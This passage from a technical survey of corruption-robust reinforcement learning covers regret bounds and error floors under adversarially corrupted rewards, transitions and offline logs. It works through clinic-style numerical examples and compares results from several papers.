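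COBE's result is consistent with the obstacle described earlier for strong adversaries, because Wei and colleagues assume a weak one. Their adversary chooses each episode's corruption based only on previous episodes, whereas a strong one could target COBE's cautious copies, just as it can target the slow layers in a bandit. Wu and colleagues show that if an algorithm that does not know the corruption budget guarantees √T + T^αC^β against a strong adversary, then α + β/2 must be at least 1. This rules out the bound √T + C, where α = 0 and β = 1.

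Choosing among copies normally adds regret of order √T, even when one policy is much better than the rest. Wei and colleagues' second method, G-COBE, reduces this to order 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in value between the best policy and the next best. It first runs the copies for a limited time and identifies the policy used most often by the copy with the smallest assumed budget. It then follows this policy most of the time and occasionally runs COBE on all the others. If the others perform almost as well or better, it increases the assumed budget and selects a new candidate. When two policies are tied for best, Δ is 0 and the bound returns to √T.

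### MDPs with many states

Counting visits to each state is impractical when there are millions of states. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has d known features, and rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on them. Lykouris and colleagues prove a bound for this setting that includes a term of order C²√T, omitting factors of d and H. Over a million episodes, this term exceeds a million once C is above about 32.

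Widening the confidence intervals is not enough to get a linear corruption term here. Wei and colleagues show this with a linear bandit, which is a linear MDP with one step. The bandit has a single weight, whose true value is 1. In the first 100 rounds, the actions have features −1 and 1, and the adversary changes the rewards to match a weight of −1. In later rounds, the features are only −0.01 and 0.01, and the rewards are uncorrupted.

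Least squares gives each observation influence in proportion to the square of its feature. One early observation therefore counts as much as 10,000 later ones, and the 100 false rewards outweigh the genuine ones for a million rounds. During those rounds, the estimated weight is negative and the learner chooses the wrong action, losing 0.02 each time and about 20,000 in total. Widening the confidence interval equally in both directions doesn't change which action looks better. In general, the regret is of order √(CT).

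Wei and colleagues avoid this with a different algorithm, which is computationally inefficient but has regret of order √T + C. The regret bound for their efficient version replaces C with the root-sum-of-squares measure, which is about √(CT) when there are a few large changes in a long run.

Ye and colleagues extend uncertainty weighting from bandits to MDPs. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it uses uncertainty weights to fit a function to the observed rewards plus the predicted value of the next state. That prediction includes a bonus for uncertainty, so an error in the bonus can affect all earlier steps. The algorithm must therefore keep the bonuses simple, for example by computing them from a small, representative sample of the data.

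For a known budget, the regret is of order

√(THD log N) + DC,

where D is the sum of the eluder dimensions of the H steps, and N again measures the size of the function class. Wei and colleagues' method for general functions covers some classes that this one doesn't, but its bound contains the root-sum-of-squares measure and its planning step is generally intractable.

Both methods estimate values directly. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) instead studies learners that estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them. It measures uncertainty about those probabilities, whereas the earlier methods measured it about rewards or values.

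## Can a learner cope with adversarial transitions?

The bounds for corrupted MDPs assume one underlying MDP that the adversary alters by a limited amount. Bandit learners do not need this assumption, since Exp3 has regret of order √(KT) even if every reward is arbitrary. In MDPs, regret of order √T is possible if only the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, but if the transitions do too, regret can grow exponentially with the number of steps H. Even a learner with enough information may then be unable to compute a good policy in reasonable time.

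In these results, the benchmark is usually the best fixed policy, judged by the rewards and transitions that each episode actually had.

### Arbitrary rewards, fixed transitions

Suppose a clinic's drugs always work the same way, but their prices change from patient to patient. Each policy then has a fixed probability of reaching each state and choosing each drug there. These probabilities form the policy's occupancy measure. The policy's expected reward in an episode is the sum of that episode's rewards, weighted by the occupancy measure. Because the probabilities never change, the learner can estimate them from all its past episodes.

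*Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) uses this to obtain regret of order HS√(AT), where S is the total number of states across all steps. The learner doesn't know the transitions in advance and sees rewards only for the actions it takes. With five steps (H), ten states (S), two actions (A) and a million episodes (T), HS√(AT) is about 71,000, or 0.07 per episode out of a possible 5.

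### A secret sequence

Suppose a treatment consists of H visits. At each visit, the doctor chooses one of two drugs, and the patient recovers only if every choice is right. The right sequence is the same for all patients. After each visit, the doctor sees a red or blue test result. One colour means that every drug so far was right, and the other means that at least one was wrong. For each visit of each patient, the adversary tosses a coin to decide which colour means which.

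The doctor therefore sees a random colour whatever drug the patient took. The doctor can learn only from the final outcome, which shows just whether the whole sequence was right. The number of possible sequences doubles with each visit, from 8 with three visits to 1,048,576 with 20. The doctor can do no better than try them one by one, which with 20 visits loses on average about 523,000 of a million possible recoveries. A fixed policy that ignores the colours and gives the right sequence cures everyone, so all of these losses count as regret.

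If the colours had a fixed meaning that the doctor knew, the doctor would notice each wrong drug immediately and lose at most one patient per visit, or 20 in total.

*Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved a lower bound with a construction of this kind, and *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour, 2026) gives a simpler version. In both, the outcome is noisy, so the right sequence succeeds only slightly more often than the others. The problem is then as hard as a bandit with 2^H arms, and the regret is at least of order √(2^H·T), or T if T is smaller. The table shows both versions for a million patients.

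| Visits | Possible sequences | Most failures, colours with a known meaning | Average failures, random colours | Order of regret, random colours and noisy outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 16 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 512 | 32,000 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 15 | 16,384 | 181,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 20 | 523,000 | 1,000,000 |

The problem is hard even if the adversary tosses all its coins before the first patient arrives and so can't react to the doctor. The same sequence of actions is right throughout, so the difficulty doesn't come from a changing best policy. For any fixed number of visits H, the regret eventually grows like √T, but only once the number of patients T exceeds about 2^H, which is about a trillion for 40 visits.

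Schlisselberg and colleagues prove that, with A actions and S states at each step, the best possible regret is of order √(A^H·ST), up to logarithms. Regret here is measured against Markov policies, which choose an action based only on the step and the current state. The exponential term comes from the learner's lack of information about the transitions. They show that it disappears if the learner sees each episode's transition probabilities afterwards, even if it still sees only the rewards of its own actions. In the example, a doctor who learned after each patient what the colours had meant could find the first wrong drug, and would again lose at most 20 patients.

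### Opponents in games

Tian and colleagues proved their bound for Markov games, which are MDPs where an opponent also acts at every step and influences the next state. Their learner doesn't see the opponent's actions. According to Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, seeing them is not enough in general. They prove lower bounds for two kinds of opponent:

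- If the opponent follows one fixed policy that may depend on everything that has happened in the episode, regret can be of order min(T, 2^H).
- If the opponent picks one of H Markov policies at random in each episode, regret can be of order min(T, 2^H)/H.

The learner doesn't know how the opponent uses its memory in the first case, or which policy the opponent has picked in the second. If the opponent instead reveals its policy after each episode, the paper's algorithm has regret of order √T compared with Markov policies, times a factor only polynomial in H.

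The comparison with Markov policies matters because policies with memory can do better when transitions change. For instance, if drug X works for half the patients and drug Y for the other half, a doctor who remembers how a patient responded to X can choose better at the next visit. In *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) show that the best policy may have to depend on the episode's history. The best possible regret against such history-dependent policies is of order √((SA)^H·T).

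However, sometimes no learner can come close to this benchmark. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the learner earns 1 if its last action matches the opponent's, and the opponent chooses all its actions at random. With 20 steps and 1,000 episodes, any learner earns 500 on average. But hardly any two episodes share the same first 19 opponent actions, so in hindsight some policy that remembers those actions would have matched almost every last action. The regret is therefore about 500, even if the opponent reveals its policy after each episode.

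Tian and colleagues use a weaker benchmark, the reward that the learner could guarantee against the worst possible opponent, and obtain regret of order T^(2/3). In the secret-sequence example, an opponent with full control over the transitions could prevent every recovery, so this benchmark is 0 and every doctor meets it.

### Enough information, too much computation

The doctor's calculations are easy, but the colours contain no useful information. In other cases, the learner has all the information it needs but can't process it fast enough. If it sees all rewards and transition probabilities after each episode, it can work out how every policy would have performed and run Hedge with the policies as experts. With 20 steps, ten states at each step and two actions, there are 2²⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies. The regret depends on this number only through its logarithm, so over a million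 episodes it is about 235,000 out of a possible 20 million, ignoring constants.

This bound is of order √(H³ST log A). Schlisselberg and colleagues credit it to *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) and prove that no algorithm can improve on its order. But the learner would have to update more than 10⁶⁰ weights after each episode.

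Several results suggest that no efficient method can replace this calculation in general. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) describes a game with two states and two actions per player in which an efficient way to learn the best response to a fixed opponent would also solve "learning parity with noise", a problem conjectured to have no polynomial-time algorithm. Liu and colleagues make the more standard assumption that not every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, and show that no polynomial-time learner can then guarantee regret that is polynomial in the size of the game and sublinear in T. This holds even if the learner knows the game and the opponent picks from a short, known list of policies and reveals its choice after each episode.

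*Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) proves that achieving sublinear regret is NP-hard with only three steps when rewards and transitions are both adversarial. The obstacle here is computation rather than a lack of information, since a secret sequence of three binary choices has only eight candidates. The number of policies is still exponential in the number of states.

### A budget for the transitions

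In the secret-sequence example, the transitions change completely from one patient to the next. In *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023) limit such changes with a budget C_P, measured in the same way as Chen and colleagues' budget. They compare each episode's transitions with whichever fixed transition probabilities make the total difference smallest, so they don't need a true MDP. For the secret sequence, these fixed probabilities make both colours equally likely. Each actual transition still differs from them by 1, so with 20 visits per patient, C_P grows by about 20 for each patient.

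With a known budget, their algorithm has regret of order

√T + C_P,

no matter how the rewards change. Earlier algorithms for corrupted MDPs could have linear regret under arbitrary rewards, even with C_P = 0.

The algorithm builds on the one for fixed transitions and uses losses instead of rewards. When the learner visits a state, it divides the observed loss by u, an upper bound on its probability of visiting that state. If the transitions are fixed, this doesn't overestimate the loss on average. But suppose u is 0.01 and the adversary sends the learner to the state with certainty in one episode. A loss of 1 then counts as 100, which makes a good policy that relies on this state look much worse than it is.

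In general, transition corruption of size c in one episode can raise a state's estimated loss by about c/u on average. The learner could subtract this amount if it knew which episodes were corrupted. It knows only that the total is at most C_P and that a single episode accounts for at most 2H. It therefore uses an "amortized bonus":

1. For each state, it groups the episodes by the size of u, with one group for values between 1/2 and 1, another for values between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on.
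2. In the first C_P/(2H) episodes of each group, it subtracts 4H/u from the state's estimated loss.
3. In later episodes of the group, it subtracts nothing.

With five steps and a budget of 1,000, the learner subtracts 20/u in the first 100 episodes of each group. The deductions may come at the wrong times, but over the whole run they total at least as much as the adversary's distortion.

The deductions also make bad policies look better, which can add to the regret. The learner plans to visit the state with probability at most u, so each deduction adds at most u × 20/u = 20. The total is at most 2,000 per group, or twice the budget. About log₂ T groups matter, so the regret added for each state is of order C_P log T.

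The learner also widens its confidence intervals for the transition probabilities in proportion to C_P. It updates its policy with a rule that limits the effect of very large loss estimates in rarely visited states.

The full bound multiplies C_P by a large factor, HS⁴A apart from logarithms, where S again counts the states of all steps. With five steps, ten states and two actions, each unit of corruption adds 100,000 to the bound. A corruption budget of 50 adds 5 million, which is the most a learner can lose in a million episodes.

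If the budget is unknown, the learner can run copies with different assumed budgets, as COBE does, and obtain regret of the same order, up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound for strong adversaries doesn't apply, because here the adversary fixes all the MDPs before the run.

### Which MDP judges the benchmark?

Jin and colleagues evaluate the comparison policy in the changing MDPs, while Wei and colleagues evaluate it in the uncorrupted MDP. As in bandits, the changing MDPs are the right standard if the corruption affects real outcomes, and the uncorrupted MDP is the right standard if the corruption only falsifies records.

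Regret in the changing MDPs and regret in the uncorrupted MDP differ by at most order C_P + C_R, where C_R is the total reward corruption. As with expert advice, the √T + C_P bound for the changing MDPs therefore implies a bound of √T + C_P + C_R for the uncorrupted one, which is the best possible order, but the reverse doesn't hold. Suppose the transition budget is 100 and the adversary changes one reward by 1 in each of a million episodes. The bound for the changing MDPs is then 1,100, ignoring the other factors. Converting Wei and colleagues' bound to regret in the changing MDPs leaves the C_R term, which is a million here, so the converted bound exceeds a million.

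When most rewards follow fixed distributions, Jin and colleagues can replace √T with U + √(U·C_R), where U depends on the gaps between actions. The √(U·C_R) term resembles Ito's bound for corrupted losses. This version requires C_P as an input.

### A few adversarial steps

A corruption budget is of little use if the adversary controls the same step in every episode. For example, one router in a communication network may be vulnerable while the rest work normally. If the adversary can redirect all traffic at that router, C_P grows by up to 2 per episode, so the bound √T + C_P can grow linearly in T.

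Schlisselberg and colleagues study a model in which the transitions at Λ fixed steps of each episode may be arbitrary in every state, while those at all other steps stay the same. This limits the steps at which the adversary can change the transitions, but not how much it can change them. The rewards may be arbitrary at every step.

Suppose patients change hospitals between the 10th and 11th of 20 visits, and the adversary controls their condition on arrival. Under a given policy, the chance that a patient is healthy at visit 15 then varies between episodes, so the policy no longer has a fixed occupancy measure. But once we know the patient's state and drug at visit 10 and their state at visit 11, the chance that they are healthy at visit 15 depends only on fixed transitions and the policy.

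The learner therefore keeps a separate set of probabilities for each such combination. The adversary controls only how likely each combination is, and the learner treats that likelihood as part of the episode's changing losses. This turns the problem back into one with arbitrary losses and fixed transitions. The drawback is the number of combinations, which with ten states and two drugs is 200 for one adversarial step and up to 40,000 for two.

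The next table gives the main term of the regret, ignoring logarithms, where S is the number of states at each step. The last column gives the factor by which one more adversarial step multiplies this term when there are ten states and two actions.

| Comparison policies | Adversarial steps | Order of regret | Factor per extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| with memory | anywhere | H·S^Λ·√(TSA^(Λ+1)) | 14.1 |
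| with memory | consecutive | H·√(TS^(Λ+2)A^(Λ+1)) | 4.5 |
| Markov | consecutive | H·√(TS³A^(Λ+1)) | 1.4 |

The second row uses the bound from the paper's theorem, which is larger than the bound in its abstract by a factor of √S. Learning the fixed transitions adds another term of order H²S√(AT) in every row.

For the clinic with 20 visits, ten states, two drugs and a million patients, the first row gives 1.3 million for one adversarial step and 18 million for two, out of a possible 20 million. The third row gives 1.3 million and 1.8 million, but its algorithm is computationally inefficient, whereas the first row's algorithm runs in time polynomial in S^Λ and A^Λ.

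A budget remains the better model for small changes that can occur anywhere. If the adversary changes each of the 19 transitions between visits by 0.0001 in every episode, C_P is only 1,900 after a million episodes. In the other model, all 19 steps would count as adversarial.

Both algorithms of Schlisselberg and colleagues require the learner to know which steps are adversarial. A learner that doesn't know this can run one copy of the algorithm for each possible set of adversarial steps, which takes 171 copies if two of 19 steps are adversarial. A bandit algorithm then chooses which copy acts in each episode. Since each copy learns only from the episodes in which it acts, the learner must pick copies at random in some episodes, and the regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T. Schlisselberg and colleagues doubt that this rate is optimal.

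## What does a corrupted fraction mean in reinforcement learning?

In a bandit, each round gives one reward, so corrupting 1 percent of the feedback has a clear meaning. In an MDP, each episode has many steps, so corrupting 1 percent of the steps is not the same as corrupting 1 percent of the episodes.

Suppose each patient visits the clinic 20 times, and each visit independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a false record. About 18 percent of patients (1 − 0.99²⁰) then have at least one false record. An adversary choosing 1 percent of the records to corrupt could confine them to 1 percent of patients or spread them over 20 percent. Under a model that limits the share of corrupted episodes, a patient with one false record counts the same as a patient with 20. If errors are random, keeping that share at 1 percent requires an error rate of about 0.05 percent per record.

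The effect of false records also depends on whether chance or an adversary picks them. Suppose 1 percent of all records are false. With ten states and two drugs, there are 20 combinations of state and drug, and the rarest accounts for at most 5 percent of the records. If the errors are random, about 1 percent of that combination's records are false. An adversary can concentrate the errors on that combination and falsify at least 20 percent of its records.

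### From regret to the quality of the final policy

Work on a corrupted fraction usually measures the quality of the learner's final policy rather than its regret. One reason is that the learner may not choose the actions in its data, as when it learns from old hospital records. Another is that a constant share of corruption can hide small differences between policies forever. The learner then loses a little reward in every episode and its regret grows linearly, so the useful measure is the loss per episode, which is the value of the best policy in the uncorrupted MDP minus the value of the learner's policy.

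Suppose treatment Y keeps half of all patients healthy at all 20 visits and does nothing for the others. Treatment X does the same for either 50.5 or 49.5 percent of patients. A patient's total reward is 20 or 0, so X is better or worse than Y by 0.1 on average. If the true figure is 49.5 percent, an adversary who controls 1 percent of episodes can make enough of X's failures look like successes to raise the observed figure to 50.5 percent. The learner then sees the same data as it would if the true figure were 50.5 percent, so whichever treatment it picks, it loses an average of 0.1 per patient in one of the two cases. A loss like this, which remains however much data arrives, is called an error floor.

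### Corrupted episodes during learning

In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the adversary corrupt at most a fraction ε of the episodes. In those episodes, the adversary sees each action, the true reward and the true next state, and can then report any reward and next state instead.

Their MDPs have no fixed length. A discount factor γ below 1 reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion for each step of delay, so a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total. For γ = 0.95 this is 20, as in an episode of 20 steps. They prove that for every algorithm there is an MDP in which, with probability at least 1/4, the final policy falls short of the best one by at least

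ε/(2(1 − γ)).

With ε = 1 percent, this is 0.1, the same loss as in the example with treatments X and Y.

Their upper bounds are for the natural policy gradient, a standard method that uses least squares to estimate how good each action is under the current policy, then makes the better actions slightly more likely. If false rewards lie between 0 and 1, corrupting a fraction ε of the episodes adds at most order ε to the mean squared error of these estimates. The floor scales with the square root of this error, so it is of order √ε. If false rewards can be any size, least squares fails, so their Filtered Policy Gradient algorithm first removes observations with an unusually strong influence on the fit. This limits the squared error to order √ε and the floor to order ε^(1/4). Neither algorithm needs to know ε.

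The part of the error that does vanish shrinks slowly. Halving it requires four times as many policy updates and 16 times as many episodes per update, or 64 times as many episodes in total.

The other factors in the bounds are also large. For an MDP with a finite number of states and A actions, the floor with bounded false rewards is

√(Aκε/(1 − γ)⁵),

ignoring constants. Here κ is 1 if the learner can start its episodes in the states that matter to the best policy, and larger if its starting states cover them poorly. With two actions, γ = 0.95 and κ = 1, the floor is below 20, the largest possible total reward, only if ε is less than about 0.006 percent. If the learner has to find the important states itself, the floor rises to order d²ε^(1/7) for d features, and the learner needs to know ε.

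Experiments were more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 1 percent of episodes in six simulated robot-control tasks by reversing the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. TRPO, a widely used policy gradient method, failed in all six, while a version with filtering did about as well as TRPO without corruption. When they multiplied the reversed rewards by 100, a simulated cheetah trained with TRPO learned to run backward. Small multiples did little harm to TRPO in the one task they examined in detail, as the result for bounded rewards suggests. The attack was simple, so a cleverer adversary might do more damage.

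The paper leaves open whether the floor can be reduced from √ε or ε^(1/4) to the ε of the lower bound. For MDPs with few states and bounded rewards, the regret bound of Wu and colleagues implies a floor linear in ε if the learner knows the corruption budget C. Their bound includes a corruption term SAC, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. If an adversary alters εT steps over T episodes, this term is SAε per episode, up to logarithms. With ten states, two actions and ε = 1 percent, that is 0.2 out of a possible 1. This floor grows with the number of states, but the natural policy gradient avoids that growth when it has good starting states.

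### Learning from a log

In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has a log of past decisions and cannot try actions itself. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies this case with a log of N records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The adversary reads the log and replaces any εN records.

They prove that in a linear MDP with d features, no algorithm can guarantee a loss below order

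dHε.

The proof uses the rarest combination of state and action. In the clinic with 20 combinations, falsifying a fifth of the rarest one's records can shift its average reward by 0.2. If that combination then looks 0.1 better than the alternative, it may really be 0.1 worse. A learner that faces this choice at all 20 visits may lose 2 of a possible 20 in total reward. With 100 or more features, corrupting 1 percent of the log is enough to make the bound as large as the total reward.

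For this attack, the adversary only has to know which combination is rarest and falsify the rewards in that combination's records. It doesn't have to read the log or change anything else. The learner can't avoid the problem by planning the data collection in advance, because some combination always accounts for at most 1/d of the records.

The upper bounds depend on how well the log covers the possible decisions. Let ξ measure the coverage of the least covered direction in feature space. If every combination of state and action has its own feature, ξ is the share of records for the rarest combination. When rewards have little noise, Zhang and colleagues obtain a floor of order

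H³ε/ξ,

and the remaining error shrinks like 1/√N. Since ξ is at most 1/d, the best case is H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but not in H. The learner doesn't need to know ε if its regression method doesn't. If ξ is below ε, the adversary can falsify every record of the rarest combination and the bound guarantees nothing.

Real logs seldom cover everything, because doctors avoid treatments they think are bad. The learner can still try to match any policy that the log covers. The measure of coverage is again called κ. With a finite number of states, it is the largest ratio of how often the policy uses a combination of state and action to how often that combination appears in the log. The algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it lowers its estimate for an action when the log contains little evidence about it. For large d, the floor is then of order H²d√(κε). Zhang and colleagues don't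 know whether √ε is necessary here, and their simulations suggest that there may be a better way to lower the estimates.

Without full coverage, the learner has to know a limit on ε. Suppose 1 percent of a log's records are for drug X, all with a reward of 1, and the rest are for drug Y, with an average reward of 0.5. If the log is genuine, X is better by 0.5. But an adversary with ε = 1 percent could have changed every record for X from 0 to 1, and then Y is better by 0.5. An algorithm whose loss vanishes on genuine logs must choose X, so it loses 0.5 when the log has been corrupted this way. An online learner could give X to more patients to find out which drug is better, as long as the adversary's share stays at 1 percent.

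The dHε bound also looks discouraging for modern systems, which may have more features than episodes. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, although the learner doesn't know which. The adversary reads the log and may corrupt a fraction ε of whole episodes. If the log covers the best policy, the floor is of order

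H³√(κsε),

so d no longer matters apart from logarithms. The remaining error shrinks like N^(−1/4), which means that halving it takes 16 times as many episodes.

This result requires an impractical regression method. With a polynomial-time regression method, the floor becomes H³√(κs)·ε^(1/4). The algorithm must still search for weights with at most s nonzero entries, and the paper gives no efficient way to do this.

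Under full coverage, Tran and colleagues' floor is of order H³s√ε/ξ. They compare it with an earlier floor that contains √d·ε in place of s√ε. The new floor is smaller only if ε exceeds s²/d, which is 1 percent when ten of 10,000 features matter. At lower levels of corruption, the main advantage of their result is that the learner can manage with fewer episodes than features. They suspect that a better regression method would lower their floor.

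If the total amount of corruption in a log is fixed, rather than its share of the data, the error it adds shrinks toward zero as the log grows. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) bounds the total corruption over n episodes by ζ and assumes that the learner knows ζ. In a linear MDP with feature dimension d, corruption adds an error of order dζ/n, which matches a known lower bound. For d = 20 and ζ = 1,000, dζ/n is 0.2 with 100,000 episodes and 0.02 with a million.

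If ζ grows in proportion to n, their error stays constant as n grows and is linear in the corrupted share. This linear dependence would improve on √ε if it held under partial coverage. Ye and Yang say their result needs coverage of only a single policy, but Tran and colleagues list it under full coverage, so it is unclear whether the improvement holds.

### Q-learning with randomly timed corruption

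Q-learning keeps a table that estimates, for each state and action, the discounted total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The data come from a fixed policy, and the usual measure of success is the largest error in the table. If that error is e, a policy that always takes the highest-rated action loses at most 2e/(1 − γ).

*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) applies Huber contamination to the rewards. The adversary knows the history and can choose false rewards of any size, but the steps at which they occur are random. Genuine rewards need only have a standard deviation of at most some finite σ.

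Their algorithm uses trimmed means of past rewards and discards implausible estimates. Its floor is of order

σ√ε/(λ(1 − γ)),

where λ is the share of steps spent on the rarest combination. The result holds for data from a single long trajectory, where each state depends on the one before. Over T steps, the remaining error shrinks like √(τ/T), where τ is roughly the number of steps the process takes to forget its starting state.

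They also prove that an error of order σ√ε/(1 − γ) is unavoidable, even if the learner sees a reward for every combination at every step. A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose an action's observed reward is 10 in 1 percent of steps and 0 otherwise. The true reward may be 10 that often, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, or it may always be 0 and the tens may be corrupted. If this action is available at every step and γ = 0.95, its total value is 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so every estimate is off by at least 1 in one of them.

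If the learner knew that genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, it could clip the tens, and the error in each average would be of order ε. If genuine rewards had no noise, the median would recover them exactly, so the error would have no floor.

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) later removed the factor 1/λ from the upper bound. The factor had seemed plausible because falsifying the rarest combination should do the most harm. But the coin flip doesn't depend on the combination, so on average only a fraction ε of a rare combination's rewards are false too. The new algorithm collects a long batch of data before each update, which gives it enough rewards for every combination. With σ = 1, γ = 0.95, ε = 1 percent and λ = 1 percent, the floor falls from 200 to 2, ignoring constants, and matches the lower bound.

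With 20 combinations, the same γ and λ, and a 1 percent chance of failure, the theorem applies only to batches of at least about 136 million steps.

The later paper also lets the adversary falsify the reported next state, again at random times. If this happens with probability ε′ and rewards are typically of size 1, the floor is the larger of

√ε/(1 − γ) and ε′/(1 − γ)².

A false state can mislead the learner only by as much as the values in its table differ, and the algorithm keeps those values within known limits, so the second expression is linear in ε′. It can still be larger than the first. At 1 percent corruption of each kind, the first is 2 and the second is 4. If ε and ε′ are equal, false states matter less than false rewards only when both are below 0.25 percent.

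Maity and Mitra give no lower bound for false states. Their proof also assumes that the state at each step is drawn independently, although they say it extends to a single trajectory. Such an extension would have to specify what the learner sees at the start of the next step, because seeing the true state would reveal that the reported one was false.

### Comparing the floors

The table shows only the power of ε in each result.

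| Setting | Share of what? | Who picks? | Floor achieved | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, false rewards between 0 and 1 | episodes | adversary | √ε | ε |
| Policy gradient, false rewards of any size | episodes | adversary | ε^(1/4) | ε |
| Log, full coverage | records | adversary | ε | ε |
| Log, partial coverage | records | adversary | √ε | ε |
| Sparse log, partial coverage | episodes | adversary | √ε, or ε^(1/4) with faster regression | not given |
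| Q-learning, false rewards | steps | chance | √ε | √ε |
| Q-learning, false next states | steps | chance | ε | not given |

The power is known to be optimal for logs with full coverage and for Q-learning with false rewards. These two differ because the result for logs assumes that genuine rewards are never rare and very large, while the Q-learning result allows such rewards, which an adversary can imitate.

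Powers of ε also can't be compared directly when ε is a share of steps in one result and a share of episodes in another. If 1 percent of steps are corrupted at random, √ε is 0.1 for Q-learning. With 20 steps per episode, the same errors affect 18 percent of episodes, so √ε is 0.43 for a policy gradient method with bounded false rewards.
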